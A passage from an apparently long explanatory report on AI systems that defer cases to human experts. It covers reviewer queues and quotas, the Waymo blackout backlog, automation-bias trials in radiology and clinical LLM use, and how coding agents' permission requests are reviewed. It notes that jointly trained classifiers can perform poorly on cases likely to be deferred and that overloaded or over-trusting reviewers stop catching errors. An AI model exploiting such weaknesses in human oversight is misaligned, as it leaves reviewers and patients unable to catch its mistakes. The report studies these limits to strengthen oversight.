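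If the system is verified to defer on images with the new setting, this outcome is certain. The designers may well have chosen to verify deferral on these images because they trust the machine least on unfamiliar ones, so the proof is most likely to matter on the days when the queue is longest.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where the company Waymo operates robotaxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. This is close to deferral, since the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike and created a backlog.

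According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these involved dark signals, and Waymo notes that some were ordinary traffic stops.

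Waymo told a hearing of city supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the timeline, because each request was a cautious response to an unusual situation, and the trouble came from the number of requests.

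Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer requests to remote workers, and it set up alerts for sudden rises in requests. It did not describe hiring more remote workers as the remedy. The change moved some decisions from remote workers to the cars, which was possible because Waymo could change the rule for when cars ask for help. A company that had promised regulators a proof that its cars always ask at dark signals would have had to withdraw that promise first.

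### Giving each expert a quota

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present DeCCaF, a system that keeps to a separate quota for each expert. They point out that work balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day, so DeCCaF divides cases into batches, such as one day's cases, and sets each expert's quota for each batch. The quotas can change with the staff rota without retraining.

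DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates the right answer to each case. A second model estimates how likely each expert is to be right, and can learn this from records in which only one expert looked at each case. An assigner then distributes the whole batch. Write p(i, a) for the estimated chance that decision-maker a, either an expert or the machine, is right about case i, and let A(i, a) be 1 if a gets that case and 0 otherwise. The assigner looks for the assignment that maximises

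sum over all i and a of p(i, a) · A(i, a)

where every case goes to exactly one decision-maker and every expert gets exactly their quota. The quota can also be a maximum.

When experts have limited time, a router that assigns cases one at a time can get fewer correct answers than one that considers the whole batch. Suppose two radiologists have time for one X-ray each, and the batch is one wrist and one ankle. Radiologist A is right about 95% of wrists and 90% of ankles, and B is right about 90% of wrists and 70% of ankles. A router that assigns the wrist first gives it to A, who is better at wrists. B then gets the ankle, and the expected number of correct readings is 0.95 + 0.70 = 1.65. Giving the ankle to A and the wrist to B raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

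Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, synthetic but modelled on real ones, that another model had flagged as possible fraud. The human team consisted of nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of the application. In one scenario, wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost about 6% as much as accepting a fraudster. With the cost of an accepted fraudster set to 1, the results per 100 applications were:

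| Method | Cost per 100 applications |
|---|---|
| DeCCaF | 3.40 |
| Earlier method that falls back on the next-best expert when one is full | 3.63 |
| Random assignment within the quotas | 4.00 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |

Alves and colleagues created six scenarios by varying the costs and the number of flagged applications, and reported an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of the scenarios. In the sixth, it was no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which analysts would be right were no better than guessing.

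The assignments always meet the quotas because the assigner treats them as fixed constraints. Alves and colleagues show that the classifier and the model of the experts approach the best possible ones as the data grow, but they give no bound on the cost of the final assignment when those estimates are wrong. DeCCaF also assumes that an analyst's accuracy does not depend on how many cases came before or how hard they were, which is automatically true of the simulated analysts. The assigner needs the whole batch before it can distribute any cases, so with daily batches a case that arrives in the morning may wait until evening.

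Nguyen and colleagues build the limit into training instead. Developers choose a lower and an upper bound for each decision-maker's share of the work, and training adjusts the router's choices until

lower bound ≤ average probability of choosing this expert ≤ upper bound

where the average runs over the training cases. They found this easier to control than a penalty for deferring. In one attempt to make the machine keep 20% of cases with a penalty, a weight of 1 produced a machine that kept none and a weight of 50 produced one that kept all of them.

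Dividing work evenly among experts reduced accuracy only slightly in a test by Nguyen and colleagues on images of colon tissue. The three experts were right 91%, 87% and 99% of the time. An unrestricted router sent 46% of all images to the best expert, and the system was right on 97.4% of them all. When the work was divided evenly, that expert received 26% of the images and the system was right on 96.4%. On another set of images, balancing the workload improved accuracy because the experts who had looked best in training were less consistent afterwards.

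However, the bounds apply to the average over the training set. In a version with two experts who were each supposed to get 25% of the images, the experts got 24.9% and 20.4% of the new images. Such a shortfall is harmless, but an expert could also get more than the intended share, and the method does not limit how many cases an expert gets in a day or an hour. If tomorrow's X-rays all resemble those that the router usually sends to one radiologist, that radiologist gets them all. Nguyen and colleagues leave experts whose performance changes, including through fatigue, to future work.

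### Looking at the queue before deferring

A router that tracks the queue for human review can become more selective about what it defers as the queue grows. Social media platforms particularly need this. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures of about 15,000 reviewers at Facebook for 60 billion posts a month, or about four million posts per reviewer.

In their model, the machine immediately keeps or removes each new post, and may also send it to human reviewers. The machine's decision stands until a reviewer corrects it. Let r be the expected harm per period from leaving the machine's decision in place, and ℓ the number of periods during which people would look at the post. Without review, the total expected harm is r · ℓ. If a reviewer reaches the post after d periods, the expected harm is r · d when d is less than ℓ and r · ℓ otherwise, so a review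 reduces harm only if it happens within the post's lifetime ℓ.

If the machine decides every post, each mistake lasts for the post's whole lifetime. Suppose the platform instead sends every post for review. If one post arrives each period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average, the queue grows by about half a post per period, and eventually every review comes too late. Fixed thresholds also fail, because they don't adjust to the number of posts already waiting.

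Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, sends a post for review if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q

where Q is the number of posts of the same type already in the queue. The constant β is 1/√(K · ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. Take a single type of post with r = 0.5 and a lifetime of 10,000 periods. Then β is 0.01 and the rule sends posts for review as long as no more than 50 are waiting. At one review every two periods, a post behind 50 others waits for about 100 periods, or 1% of its life.

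The average regret of this rule, meaning its extra cost per period compared with a benchmark, is at most proportional to

w · √(K · ℓ_max) + K

The two extreme policies can have regret proportional to ℓ_max, which is much worse for long-lived posts. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule can avoid regret that grows with the square root of ℓ_max.

The benchmark in the bound may match posts with reviewers' time only within windows of w periods. This limit is needed because capacity that is sufficient on average may not be available when posts need review. Lykouris and Weng give the example of a platform on which all the posts arrive early, when no reviewers are at work, and the reviewers start after the last post has expired. Total capacity over the whole period is enough for every post, so a benchmark with no windows would set a perfect result as the standard, even though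 no policy could get a single post reviewed in time.

The bound covers a sudden surge in posts, because the numbers of posts and reviewers may vary over time and the platform needn't know them in advance. But it limits only regret, which is how far the rule falls short of a benchmark with the same reviewers. If a surge leaves too few reviewers, the benchmark does badly too, so regret can be small while a lot of harm goes uncorrected.

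A queue can also stop the machine from learning. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform with text posts, half of them harmful, and short-lived videos, 95% of them harmful. The platform starts with no information about videos. The reviewers always work on the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so with high probability they never review a video. With no data on videos, the machine keeps them all on the platform. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng put posts of a poorly understood type in a separate priority queue, which holds only one post at a time so that it doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity.

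Both versions of the method assume that reviewers see exactly how harmful a post is, always correct the machine when it is wrong, and work at a known speed that doesn't depend on the length of the queue. The model doesn't cover reviewers who hurry or make more mistakes when thousands of posts are waiting.

### A threshold that depends on the backlog

KL-PBD, an algorithm presented in October 2026 in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculates what each deferral costs the cases behind it. In each round, a language model answers a question and reports one of K confidence levels. The system either passes the answer on to the user or defers the question to human experts. If B_t questions are waiting at the start of round t, A_t is 1 for a deferral and 0 otherwise, and the experts can handle C_t questions before the next round, then

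B_{t+1} = max(0, B_t + A_t − C_t)

With five questions waiting, one new deferral and two answers from the experts, four questions remain.

The system pays for each wrong answer it passes on, for each deferral, and for every round that a question spends in the queue. Let h be the language model's accuracy at the reported confidence level. The best policy defers if

h < 1 − M_t(b)/c_e

where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M_t(b) is the total cost of deferring when b questions are already waiting. M_t(b) includes the expert's time and all the extra waiting that the deferral will cause. It rises with the backlog, so the threshold falls. The experts might get an answer with a 60% chance of being right when the queue is empty, while the user gets it directly when the queue is long. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer at all.

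The algorithm has to learn h for each confidence level, but it gets feedback on whether the language model was right only when an expert answers the question. If the model's first few answers at some level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring at that level and never collect the data that would correct its overestimate of h. KL-PBD avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of h, the lowest value reasonably compatible with the answers so far. It therefore tends to defer more where it has little evidence, which gives it more data at those levels.

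Its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to K · log T if the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds, and roughly in proportion to √(K · T) in the worst case. The paper also proves that no algorithm can beat these rates in general, except by logarithmic factors in the worst case.

One of the experiments used MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The language model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. This score predicted accuracy poorly. When all 20 of Qwen3-4B's answers agreed, it was right only 79% of the time, and below full agreement its accuracy hardly varied with the score. One question arrived each round, the experts could answer one question in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight questions.

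Over 100,000 rounds, a method that used the share of agreeing answers without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of the algorithm. In a shorter test, access to the queue brought no advantage when the experts could answer every deferred question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower.

A policy can have low regret and still make many mistakes. This experiment assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a deferral and 0.03 to each round of waiting. With these penalties, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 69% or lower, so even the best policy never defers questions on which all 20 answers agree. Users get those answers directly, and 21% of them are wrong. If the hospital laid off half its experts, the best policy would have to accept more wrong answers, but KL-PBD's regret could remain just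 as small.

The model assumes that experts "always provide the correct answer", and the experiment used the answer key in place of experts. If real experts make mistakes, those mistakes reach users and also distort the system's estimate of the machine's accuracy. On the hospital's hard X-rays, the machine is right 86% of the time and the expert 90%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 79% of these X-rays. A system that treats the expert's answer as the truth would therefore estimate the machine's accuracy at only 79% and defer too often, which lengthens the queue.

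KL-PBD also assumes that every round is a fresh draw from the same mix of questions, and that the experts' speed doesn't depend on which questions they get. The first assumption rules out a day like the blackout in San Francisco. The paper points out that the second may not hold, because the questions on which the machine is least confident may also take experts longest.

### What happens when the queue is full

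When its experts have no time left, a system can give the machine's answer, let the case wait, or refuse it. Few guarantees for deferral specify which the system will do, although each option affects how useful the guarantee is.

When the experts have no capacity left, KL-PBD gives the machine's answer. In the hospital, this appears to add few errors. If 350 hard X-rays arrive and the experts read 320, the machine misreads 14% of the other 30, and the day's errors on hard X-rays come to 36.2 instead of 35. But 14% may be too low for a machine that developers trained together with its router. Alves and colleagues warn that such training lets the machine perform poorly on the cases likely to be deferred, which it would now have to decide. If it misreads 40% of them, the total is 44.

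Limited capacity also breaks a bound on the machine's error rate over the cases it keeps. The hospital's machine misreads 4% of its 700 easy X-rays and 14% of the 30 extra ones, which raises its overall rate to 4.4%. A verified guarantee that the machine defers every input in a given set fails too, as it does under any fixed limit on deferrals. The designers could still prove that for every input in the set, either an expert gets the case or the queue is full. Under this weaker guarantee, the machine could decide any number of those cases when the queue is full.

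Both guarantees still formally hold if the case waits, because neither sets a time limit, but the delay can harm patients. With a one-hour deadline, the hospital's failure rate at 300 deferrals a day is 8.0% instead of the calculated 5.8%, even though the queue is still far from unmanageable. To make the statistical guarantee meaningful again, the hospital would have to include late cases in it, which would also require promising something about arrivals and staffing.

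On Lykouris and Weng's content moderation platform, the machine's decision applies while the post waits for a reviewer. This suits decisions that people can easily reverse. A moderator can restore a post that the machine removed by mistake, though the post will have lost some readers. If the machine sends a patient home and a radiologist finds a fracture two days later, the radiologist can correct the record, but the patient may have been walking on the broken bone.

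Refusing cases, as Waymo did when it suspended rides, protects the experts and the people already in the queue, but it also turns deferral back into abstaining. If a hospital sends patients elsewhere before taking their X-rays, a verified guarantee about deferral still holds, because the router never sees those inputs. The hospital's average error may even fall if the patients it turns away are the difficult ones.

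The loss from refusing people depends on how much refusal harms them. In the fraud test by Alves and colleagues, rejecting every flagged application produced a loss of 4.79 per 100, only slightly more than the 4.58 from letting the classifier decide them all. When they made the penalty for rejecting an honest customer five times as large, the loss was 23.95 for rejecting everyone and 14.08 for the classifier.

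## Automation bias and other effects of the machine on the expert

Even a rested radiologist with plenty of time may read an X-ray differently because of what the machine did. The best-known effect is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the machine marks a healthy wrist as broken and the radiologist agrees. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. People can also rely on a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this disuse and notes that false alarms often cause it.

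A tired radiologist makes more mistakes whatever is on the screen, but one with automation bias would have read the same X-ray correctly, at the same hour, if the screen had shown something else. Justified trust is harder to tell apart from bias because it also causes some mistakes. Following a machine that is right more often than its user reduces errors overall, but the user will still copy some wrong answers. One copied mistake therefore doesn't prove bias, so researchers have to measure how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

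### How the display changes the expert's error

The guarantees use e(x), the expert's error given the features of the case. In practice, the error also depends on what else the expert sees or knows, such as a suggested answer. If z is this extra information, the error is e(x, z), and the hospital's 10% is the average of e(x, z) on the hard X-rays with no machine involved.

Under strict deferral, the expert receives the X-ray without the machine's answer, so errors of commission, which come from following its advice, need not arise. The machine can still influence the expert. Some systems display its answer anyway. A case's arrival in the queue is itself a hint, the router changes the mix of cases that experts see, and people may stop checking cases that the machine does not flag.

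Displayed answers are common in some fields. Leitão and colleagues mention that fraud analysts consider the model's score when they review a purchase. Suppose the hospital does something similar and shows the machine's reading beside each hard X-ray. This suggestion is wrong on 14% of them. The radiologist errs on 5% of the X-rays with a right suggestion and on 60% of those with a wrong one:

expert error = 0.86 × 0.05 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 12.7%

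| Machine's suggestion | Hard X-rays per day | Misread without seeing it | Misread after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 258 | 25.8 | 12.9 |
| Wrong | 42 | 4.2 | 25.2 |
| All | 300 | 30.0 | 38.1 |

In the third column, we assume that the radiologist's unaided mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Showing the machine's suggestion prevents about 13 misreadings a day but causes 21, so system risk rises from 5.8% to 6.6%, above the 6% the hospital promised. Deferring is still better than letting the machine decide, since 12.7% is below 14%, but deferring without showing the suggestion would be even better.

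With these rates, the display helps only if the suggestion is wrong on fewer than 9.1% of the X-rays where it appears. The machine is wrong on 7% of all 1,000 X-rays, so a display that looks helpful in a trial on ordinary X-rays could be harmful on the deferred ones, where the machine's error rate can be much higher. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), a study of wildlife photographs, the model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

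Leitão and colleagues warn that training the classifier and router together makes the classifier's suggestions useless to the expert on the cases it is likely to defer. If the hospital's suggestions were wrong on 40% of the deferred X-rays and the radiologist trusted them as before, the radiologist's error would be 27%.

The statistical theory can cover experts who see the classifier's suggestion. The best router still decides each case separately by comparing m(x) with e(x, z), and Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 theorem applies if the recorded answers come from experts who saw the same display. But a retrained classifier makes different suggestions, so the old records come from experts who saw a different display.

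Displaying the machine's suggestion also weakens the protection that a verified deferral offers against an attacker. In the earlier example, an attacker altered 50 hard X-rays and the proof prevented 45 misreadings. If the screen shows the machine's 50 wrong answers, the attacker influences the radiologist without changing the routing. The radiologist then misreads 30 of these X-rays instead of 5, and the proof prevents only 20 misreadings.

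### Experiments with wrong suggestions

The invented 60% is not extreme compared with the results of some experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

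| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

None of the radiologists rated these mammograms unaided, so the gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Still, the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

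Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

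Some of these effects may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label.

Doctors also follow faulty advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians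 scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no inserted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Every physician in the trial had access to the model, so the result doesn't show whether the second group would have done better without it. Half of the advice was faulty, which would be unrealistic for a good model in general use but is less so for deferred cases, as the wildlife photographs show.

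Dratsch suggested safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including telling users how confident the system is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a similar idea with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Along with the recommendations, one group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, though the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points).

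In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. This was the largest benefit from advice in these experiments, but it came with a new risk. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

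When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer. The first was 76.9% with apparent support and 34.0% without it. The second was 34.8% with apparent support and 92.0% without it. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases with apparent support, even though they had already committed to their own answer, a step that *Trusting the Tool* lists among the ways to reduce over-reliance.

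These rates show how delicate the hospital's decision about the display is. If the radiologist read each hard X-ray alone and then changed their mind at the overall rates that Chanda and colleagues found, the error would fall from 10% to 8.9%, and showing the suggestion would help. At the rates for answers with apparent support, it would rise to 11.6%. (Both figures again assume that the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.)

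Other recent trials are favourable. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model, contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented content). Cardiologists who worked with the model usually noticed them and made fewer errors overall. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested ways of combining AI with the judgement of 70 clinicians. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but working together did not prove better than the AI alone.

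Disuse, or relying too little on the machine, can also do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. On cases like these, even an expert who can see the machine's answer does worse than the machine, so a router should leave the case to the machine.

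### The deferral notice as a cue

If the machine's answer can mislead people, one remedy is to hide it and tell them only that the machine has deferred. Bondi and colleagues tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind or heat often triggers these cameras when no animal is there, so participants had to decide whether each photograph contained one. They recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs that the router had deferred. With each photograph, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither. The photographs were chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half.

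People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither message. The notice alone raised this to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult and so concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. On photographs that the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

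Right and wrong predictions were equally common, but a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a right one raised it by only 5.1. The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the AI. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so its prediction had few errors to correct. When it was wrong, people were unsure and easier to sway. In the hospital example, overlapping mistakes like these would make the displayed suggestion less useful than it appears from the table.

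The notice had a worse effect in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and the clinicians chose treatments. An AI gave a score for each condition. For some clinicians, the system withheld the scores most likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

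| What the clinician saw for the condition | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| A misleading score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The notice removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones. Their overall accuracy with the notice was not significantly lower than with no AI, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work missed 13 percentage points more needed treatments than with no AI, while those who had used one missed 2 points more. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups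 also differed in age and profession.

Bondi and colleagues' router deferred the whole photograph, whereas the clinicians could still see the AI's scores for the patient's other conditions. A hospital display that shows "arthritis likely" next to "fracture: deferred" is closer to what the clinicians saw.

An average can hide this effect. Suppose that 150 of the 300 hard X-rays show a fracture, and that the radiologist's 30 misreadings are 18 missed fractures and 12 false alarms. If the notice increased missed fractures by a third, to 24, system risk would rise only from 5.8% to 6.4%, but six more patients would go home with an untreated fracture.

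In a strict deferral system, leaving out the notice wouldn't help, because everyone knows the machine did not decide the cases in the queue. The hospital could disguise this by mixing in some easy X-rays, but these would take up the experts' time.

### A different mix of cases

The router also changes how often experts see what they are looking for. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a screening service over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms as a single set, half of which showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers.

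A change like this needn't involve any change in skill. An expert who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad should report a fracture if

P(appearance, given a fracture) / P(appearance, given no fracture) > (1 − π)/π

where π is the share of X-rays in the pile that show a fracture. Before the hospital introduced the machine, suppose 200 of the 1,000 X-rays showed one, so π was 0.2 and the threshold was 4. Among the 300 deferred X-rays, 150 show a fracture, so π is 0.5 and the threshold is 1. Take a faint line that is twice as common in broken wrists as in healthy ones. In the full pile, the chance of a fracture is one in three, and the radiologist should call the wrist healthy. In the deferred pile, it is two in three, and the radiologist should report a fracture.

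The expert's error on that X-ray has changed because of the other X-rays around it. Here the error falls, because the lower threshold is the right one for the deferred pile, and the hospital's old measurements would overstate it. But in the experiment with galaxies by Pesenti and colleagues, people who saw mostly one class became less accurate on that class, the reverse of what happened with the mammograms, so the hospital can't safely assume even the direction of the effect.

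Case mix is also harder for the theory to handle than a displayed suggestion. Each deferral changes the mix of cases the expert sees, and therefore the expert's error on other cases, so a rule that considers one case at a time can go wrong. Fatigue caused by workload creates the same problem.

### Cases that the machine does not flag

Under strict deferral, nobody reads the 700 easy X-rays, and the formula correctly counts the machine's 28 misreadings. The risk of omission arises when a hospital also relies on someone to check those X-rays, because that person may look less carefully at any the machine has marked as normal.

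*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme. The software in the study tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. Two radiologists still read every examination, and at least one of them used the software for 260,739 women. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on one without that tag.

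The faster reading may have been sensible. Of the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, 8,032 went to a consensus meeting for a closer look, and these led to 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every 7,700 tagged examinations, compared with one for every 155 in the whole group. But the count includes only detected cancers, so it leaves out any that both the software and a hurried radiologist missed.

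The software also had a safety net, which alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed them the suspicious area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half of the alerts, so they weren't simply obeying the software. They had finished their own reading before the alert appeared.

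### Results from breast screening

Screening studies can avoid estimating each of these effects because they measure how the machine and its readers perform together. In PRAIM, the AI group had 6.7 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7. Radiologists called back slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 versus 38.3. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the groups differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted these figures for the readers and for the software's assessment of each examination.

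They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. This would be real deferral, with the machine deciding 56.7% of cases. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. However, the calculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations just as they did in the study. Cancer would have been more than twice as common in those examinations as in the full set, and the radiologists might have changed their thresholds.

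The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to Sánchez, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

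The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include the cancers that PRAIM's figures could not show. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the result showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

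The MASAI results already include any mistakes radiologists made because of wrong suggestions, and the benefits outweighed them. This is consistent with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. The harm from bias depends on how often the machine is wrong, and software good enough for screening is presumably wrong much less often.

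MASAI did not test strict deferral, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also covered only one AI system in one country, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A larger trial has begun in England and will include almost 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This arrangement preserves the premise that experts judge each case as they would without the machine, at least until the meeting, but it requires people to read every case.

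### Approving an agent's requests

Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, also defer to people by asking the user's permission before a risky step, such as deleting files. The user sees the proposed step, so every request is also a suggestion, and approving a harmful step is an error of commission.

If users approve nearly all requests, it is tempting to conclude that they aren't reading them. But the approval rate depends mostly on how many requests are harmless:

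approval rate = (1 − p) × (share of harmless requests approved) + p × (share of harmful requests approved)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful, a user who catches all 20 and approves the rest has an approval rate of 98%. A user who clicks "approve" without reading has a rate of 100%. A user who reads carelessly, misses all 20 and refuses 20 harmless requests by mistake also has a rate of 98%, the same as the perfect reviewer.

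PRAIM is a real example of high agreement. Radiologists let about 95% of the examinations tagged normal pass without a consensus meeting, which is roughly what good readers would do when so few of those women have cancer.

To judge how well users review requests, a company needs to know what share of harmful requests they approve. It could estimate this by planting requests that a careful user should refuse, in a setting where approving them does no damage. If harmful requests are very rare, even careful users may overlook them, as the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues did with rare cancers.

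### Loss of skill

The effects described so far can appear as soon as the machine is in use, but skill loss takes longer. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics used AI routinely, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI after the clinics had begun using it.

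This was a single study that compared two periods, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, using AI during colonoscopy raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who always has the AI may therefore find more adenomas than before, even after becoming worse at finding them alone.

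This loss affects deferral more, because an expert who gets a case without a suggestion has to rely on unaided skill. The colonoscopy figures show a relative drop of about a fifth. If the share of fractures that the hospital's radiologist finds fell by the same proportion, missed fractures among the hard X-rays would rise from 18 a day to 46. With the 12 false alarms included, the radiologist's error rate would be 19%, above the machine's 14%.

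The comparison may be too pessimistic. The colonoscopy doctors had grown used to having help with the task they later did alone, while the hospital's radiologist still reads 300 difficult X-rays a day without help and might improve. But the radiologist no longer sees the 700 easy X-rays, which include most of the healthy wrists and ankles, and may gradually lose a sense of how much normal bones vary. Trainees who start after the machine arrives might never develop that sense.

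## Proofs that include a model of the human

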